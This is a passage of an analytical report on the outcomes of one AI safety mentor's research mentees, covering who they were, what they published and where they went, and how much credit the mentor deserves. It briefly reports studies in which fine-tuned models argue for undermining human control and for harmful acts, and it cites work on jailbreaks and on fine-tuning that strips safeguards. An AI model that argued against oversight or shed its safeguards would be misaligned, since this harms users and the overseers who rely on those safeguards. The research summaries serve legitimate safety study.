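The second was fine-tuning, or further training, which changes the model itself. The team trained one version on examples of malicious answers and another only on truthful arguments about harmless subjects, after removing 280 deceptive arguments from a set of 1,294. The table gives the share of topics on which each version argued for the statement.

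| Topics | Original model | Trained on malicious answers | Trained on harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column is more worrying for developers, because a company might train a model to be persuasive for an ordinary purpose such as selling products. The rise on conspiracy theories is large, but the 4% on harmful acts is about four topics out of 100, and the team doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. They also didn't compare the model with one trained on harmless, non-persuasive text, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning in general. Their scoring counts only arguments in favour of a statement, so a model that argues hard against a conspiracy theory scores zero.

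This project also took place outside SPAR, in the Algoverse Safety Fellowship. Vincent Chang and colleagues published the work at a workshop on AI governance. Chang, at the University of Toronto, and Thee Ho, at UC Berkeley, share first authorship. They were probably fellows, but everyone on the paper, including Pelrine, lists Algoverse as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements don't specify roles. Kowal is listed last this time, after Pelrine.

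## What mentees did next, and how much can be credited to the mentor

Anyone who wants to judge a mentor's influence has to answer four questions in order:

1. Who were the mentees? A programme's own list is the best evidence, because a shared paper can include people who came from elsewhere.
2. What did they publish, with the mentor or without?
3. Which research posts or further projects did they go on to?
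4. What would they have done if the mentor had not taken them on?

The mentor's counterfactual effect is the difference between what actually happened and the last answer. Nobody can observe it directly, and the first three answers only narrow it down. Spring 2025 is the best place to start because it is the only round with a full list of Pelrine's mentees.

### The seven mentees of Spring 2025

Four of the seven people on SPAR's list for "Information Safety" are co-authors of 2025 papers with Pelrine.

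| Mentee | Known research | Connection to the SPAR round |
|---|---|---|
| Sukanya Krishna, Luda Cohen | Veracity, the fact-checking tool | Both give SPAR as an affiliation, but the project had probably already started |
| Kushal Dev, Toshali Goel | The study of physics misconceptions | The trial most likely took place months earlier; both gave input and helped with the writing |
| Hikaru Tsujimura | Two preprints on overconfident language models | Tsujimura did the work during the round |
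| Jay Chooi | A course project on how models pass on hidden traits | Chooi did it at Harvard after the round |
| Ardy Haroen | None known | Unknown |

Four out of seven is not a success rate, because the four joined projects that other people had probably begun, and their names on the papers don't show how much they learned or did. The count also leaves out Tsujimura, who has the clearest record of new research during the round.

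In *CV/Resume*, Tsujimura (2025) describes two projects and links to a preprint for each. In the first, a group trained three sizes of Llama 3.2, Meta's open-weight model, to detect overconfidence in a model's answers. Tsujimura doesn't name the other members, who may have included Haroen or Chooi. In the second, Tsujimura worked alone, using a software library to look for signs of confidence in a model's internal activity.

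The topic probably came from the mentors. Pelrine's teams had been testing since 2023 whether models recognise claims they can't judge, and none of Tsujimura's earlier projects dealt with overconfidence. Tsujimura was interested in looking inside models before the mentorship, and had done a project of that kind on a BlueDot Impact course.

Tsujimura also names two mentors, Pelrine and Maximilian Puelma Touzel, who led the paper on the simulated election. SPAR's programme lists only Pelrine. The team therefore probably had more supervision than Pelrine could have given alone, and he should share the credit for its work with Puelma Touzel.

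Chooi kept working on AI safety, but on a different subject. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists Chooi among four students who studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's hidden traits by training on seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The project came out of a university course, so it is weak evidence of Pelrine's influence.

Haroen may have left early or worked on something that was never published. Neither would mean the mentoring failed. SPAR tells applicants that the programme will help them learn whether research is right for them, and finding out in three months that it isn't saves a lot of time.

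Paper counts also depend on the source. ML Anthology's page for Pelrine lists 18 entries, but four repeat a title already on the list. Its two entries for the physics study have different author lists, and only one includes Goel, so someone who checked only the other would count three mentees instead of four. The index also leaves out *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, the paper from Pelrine's first SPAR project.

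### Where earlier co-authors went

The 2024 jailbreak paper's team is harder to assess because no source says which members were mentees. Their later work still shows what junior researchers can go on to do after joining one of Pelrine's projects.

Julius Broomfield's progress is the best documented. Between *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* and its 2025 sequel, the team had two papers at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Broomfield was first author of one, on attacks that use several images, and Gibbs was first author of the other, an early version of *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. The full version gives equal credit to Broomfield, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and Ingebretsen.

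Broomfield then worked on *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025), which showed that further training can strip a model of its safeguards. Its seven authors include Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Pelrine is the only other author who had worked on the earlier jailbreak papers, so he most likely introduced Broomfield to the team. This is the strongest sign that a project with Pelrine can lead into an established research group.

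FAR.AI's author page for Julius Broomfield lists the paper but gives no staff title, so Broomfield may not have been employed there. According to a personal website, Broomfield is a fourth-year undergraduate at Georgia Tech, interested in attacks on AI systems and in AI's effects on what people know, including misinformation. Pelrine works on very similar subjects, and Broomfield may have picked up these interests from him or joined the project because of them. Broomfield has also worked at Microsoft and LinkedIn, which suggests good prospects even without Pelrine's mentoring.

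Gibbs and Kosak-Hine have each written at least five papers with Pelrine. After the first jailbreak paper, they worked on both workshop papers, the election simulation, and SandboxSocial, a 2025 paper on simulating social media. Both still listed Mila as their affiliation on the 2025 jailbreak paper. This shows a connection to the institute but not necessarily a paid post, because visitors and unpaid collaborators can list an affiliation too. Ingebretsen and Jason Zhang still listed UC Berkeley and Stanford in 2025.

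One co-author from 2023 seems to have returned to SPAR. Joel Christoph helped design the GPT-4 instructions for the first misinformation paper, and someone of the same name was a mentee in Spring 2025 on a project about economic risks from AI. If this is the same person, Christoph's interest in AI safety lasted at least two years, but the later project had different mentors and no obvious connection to misinformation. Pelrine might have helped keep Christoph in the field without much influence on what Christoph studied.

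### Testimonials and the programmes' own claims

There are few public accounts of Pelrine's supervision. SPAR's website quotes "Kushal, Information Safety", presumably Kushal Dev, who calls SPAR "the best place for anyone to get involved and just get started" with research. SPAR chose the quotation for a recruitment page, and it doesn't mention Pelrine. Another mentee on the page describes a mentor who shared contacts and made time for individual meetings, but on a different project. Tsujimura's CV gives the mentors' names and the topic, but not how they worked. An applicant who wants to know how often Pelrine meets his teams, or how quickly he reads drafts, would do better to ask former members, including some who aren't named on a paper.

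A third testimonial comes from Greta, also from another project, who received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the round and started the job just as the round ended. Greta thinks SPAR helped, and it may well have, but someone who gets an offer like that within three months was probably a strong candidate when the round began.

SPAR says that its research has led to full-time job offers for mentees, but it doesn't say how many. It also says that most projects lead to papers, but that doesn't show how individual mentees did. A project with a team of seven would count as a success even if only two mentees were on its paper.

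SPAR's page for its Demo Day on 11 May 2025 says that NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, had already accepted projects from that round. But NeurIPS was still taking submissions for its 2025 conference that day, so unless SPAR updated the page later, it must have been counting work from before the round. The joint papers by Pelrine's mentees have the same problem.

AI Safety Camp makes similar claims. *ai safety camp 10 outputs* (2025), the organisers' summary of the tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, reports published papers, grants for follow-up research and moves into full-time AI safety work. It also gives no totals. An applicant can't use either programme's claims to work out the chance of a paper or a job, or to tell which programme offers the better chance.

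A survey of former mentees would help if it reported how many people the organisers asked, how many replied and what they were doing before the mentorship. The number of replies matters because people with good news are more likely to answer. If 40 of 100 former mentees reply and 30 of them have research jobs, the survey will show 75%, but the true figure for all 100 could be from 30% to 90%.

### What would have happened anyway

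Even a complete record of mentees' jobs and papers would overstate a mentor's effect, because mentors choose people who are likely to do well. In SPAR's first round, mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants (40%). The organisers noticed that those accepted tended to have good machine learning research experience. People with that experience often publish and find research jobs without SPAR.

Admission didn't depend on ability alone. Mentors saw applications from UC Berkeley students first, and they accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere. Some of the rejected applicants from elsewhere may have been as good as some of the Berkeley students who got in. These figures cover all the projects in the round, not just Pelrine's, and they are a poor guide to later rounds because the programme has since grown more than tenfold.

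Suppose 60% of a mentor's former mentees have research jobs two years later, compared with 45% of equally strong applicants whom the mentor turned down. The mentor's effect is then about 15 percentage points, not 60. On a team of seven, that is roughly one more person with a research job, which would be impossible to detect from one team because any single person's career changes the team's rate by 14 points.

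How much credit Pelrine deserves also depends on what his mentees would have done without him. Krishna was on another SPAR project in the same round, about aligning groups of interacting AI systems, and would have been in the programme anyway. At least eleven other people were on more than one project that spring, including one on three. For someone like this, the right comparison is between two mentors, and the difference could be small.

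Tsujimura had alternatives outside SPAR as well. Between October 2024 and September 2025, Tsujimura went through four training programmes, one after another:

- BlueDot's alignment course, which ended the month SPAR began;
- SPAR itself;
- a machine-learning course with weekly projects;
- a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, on the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out.

Tsujimura was already moving from neuroscience into AI safety before meeting Pelrine, so Pelrine can't take credit for that decision, though he may have influenced what Tsujimura worked on. In a later profile on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, Tsujimura still lists research on overconfidence among recent work.

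It is also unclear which supervisor deserves the credit. Reihaneh Rabbany advised both jailbreak papers and co-authored 10 of the 14 different papers that ML Anthology lists for Pelrine. Jean-François Godbout co-authored six. Both also supervised Pelrine's PhD, so some of what his mentees learn from him probably started with them. An author-contribution statement can show who advised and who supervised day to day, but not whose advice was decisive.

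These objections apply much more strongly to some kinds of influence than others. A capable student would probably have published something anyway, so a first paper alone is weak evidence. The same student would have been much less likely to write about those subjects with those people. Pelrine proposed the projects and worked with the same people repeatedly, and some of them took on more each time. Orlovskiy began as an extra annotator and led the next paper. Broomfield went from a supporting role to first author within months. Pelrine gave them these chances, though someone else might have given them similar ones.

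A mentor who wants better evidence can start before the round by asking applicants what they will do if they don't get a place. The mentor can also keep a list of the people they nearly accepted and, with permission, ask them and the mentees the same few questions a year later. At the end of the project, the mentor can ask each mentee to write down what they did, which would show who had joined work already under way. One round would still be too small to prove anything, so the mentor would have to ask the same questions in several rounds and combine the answers.
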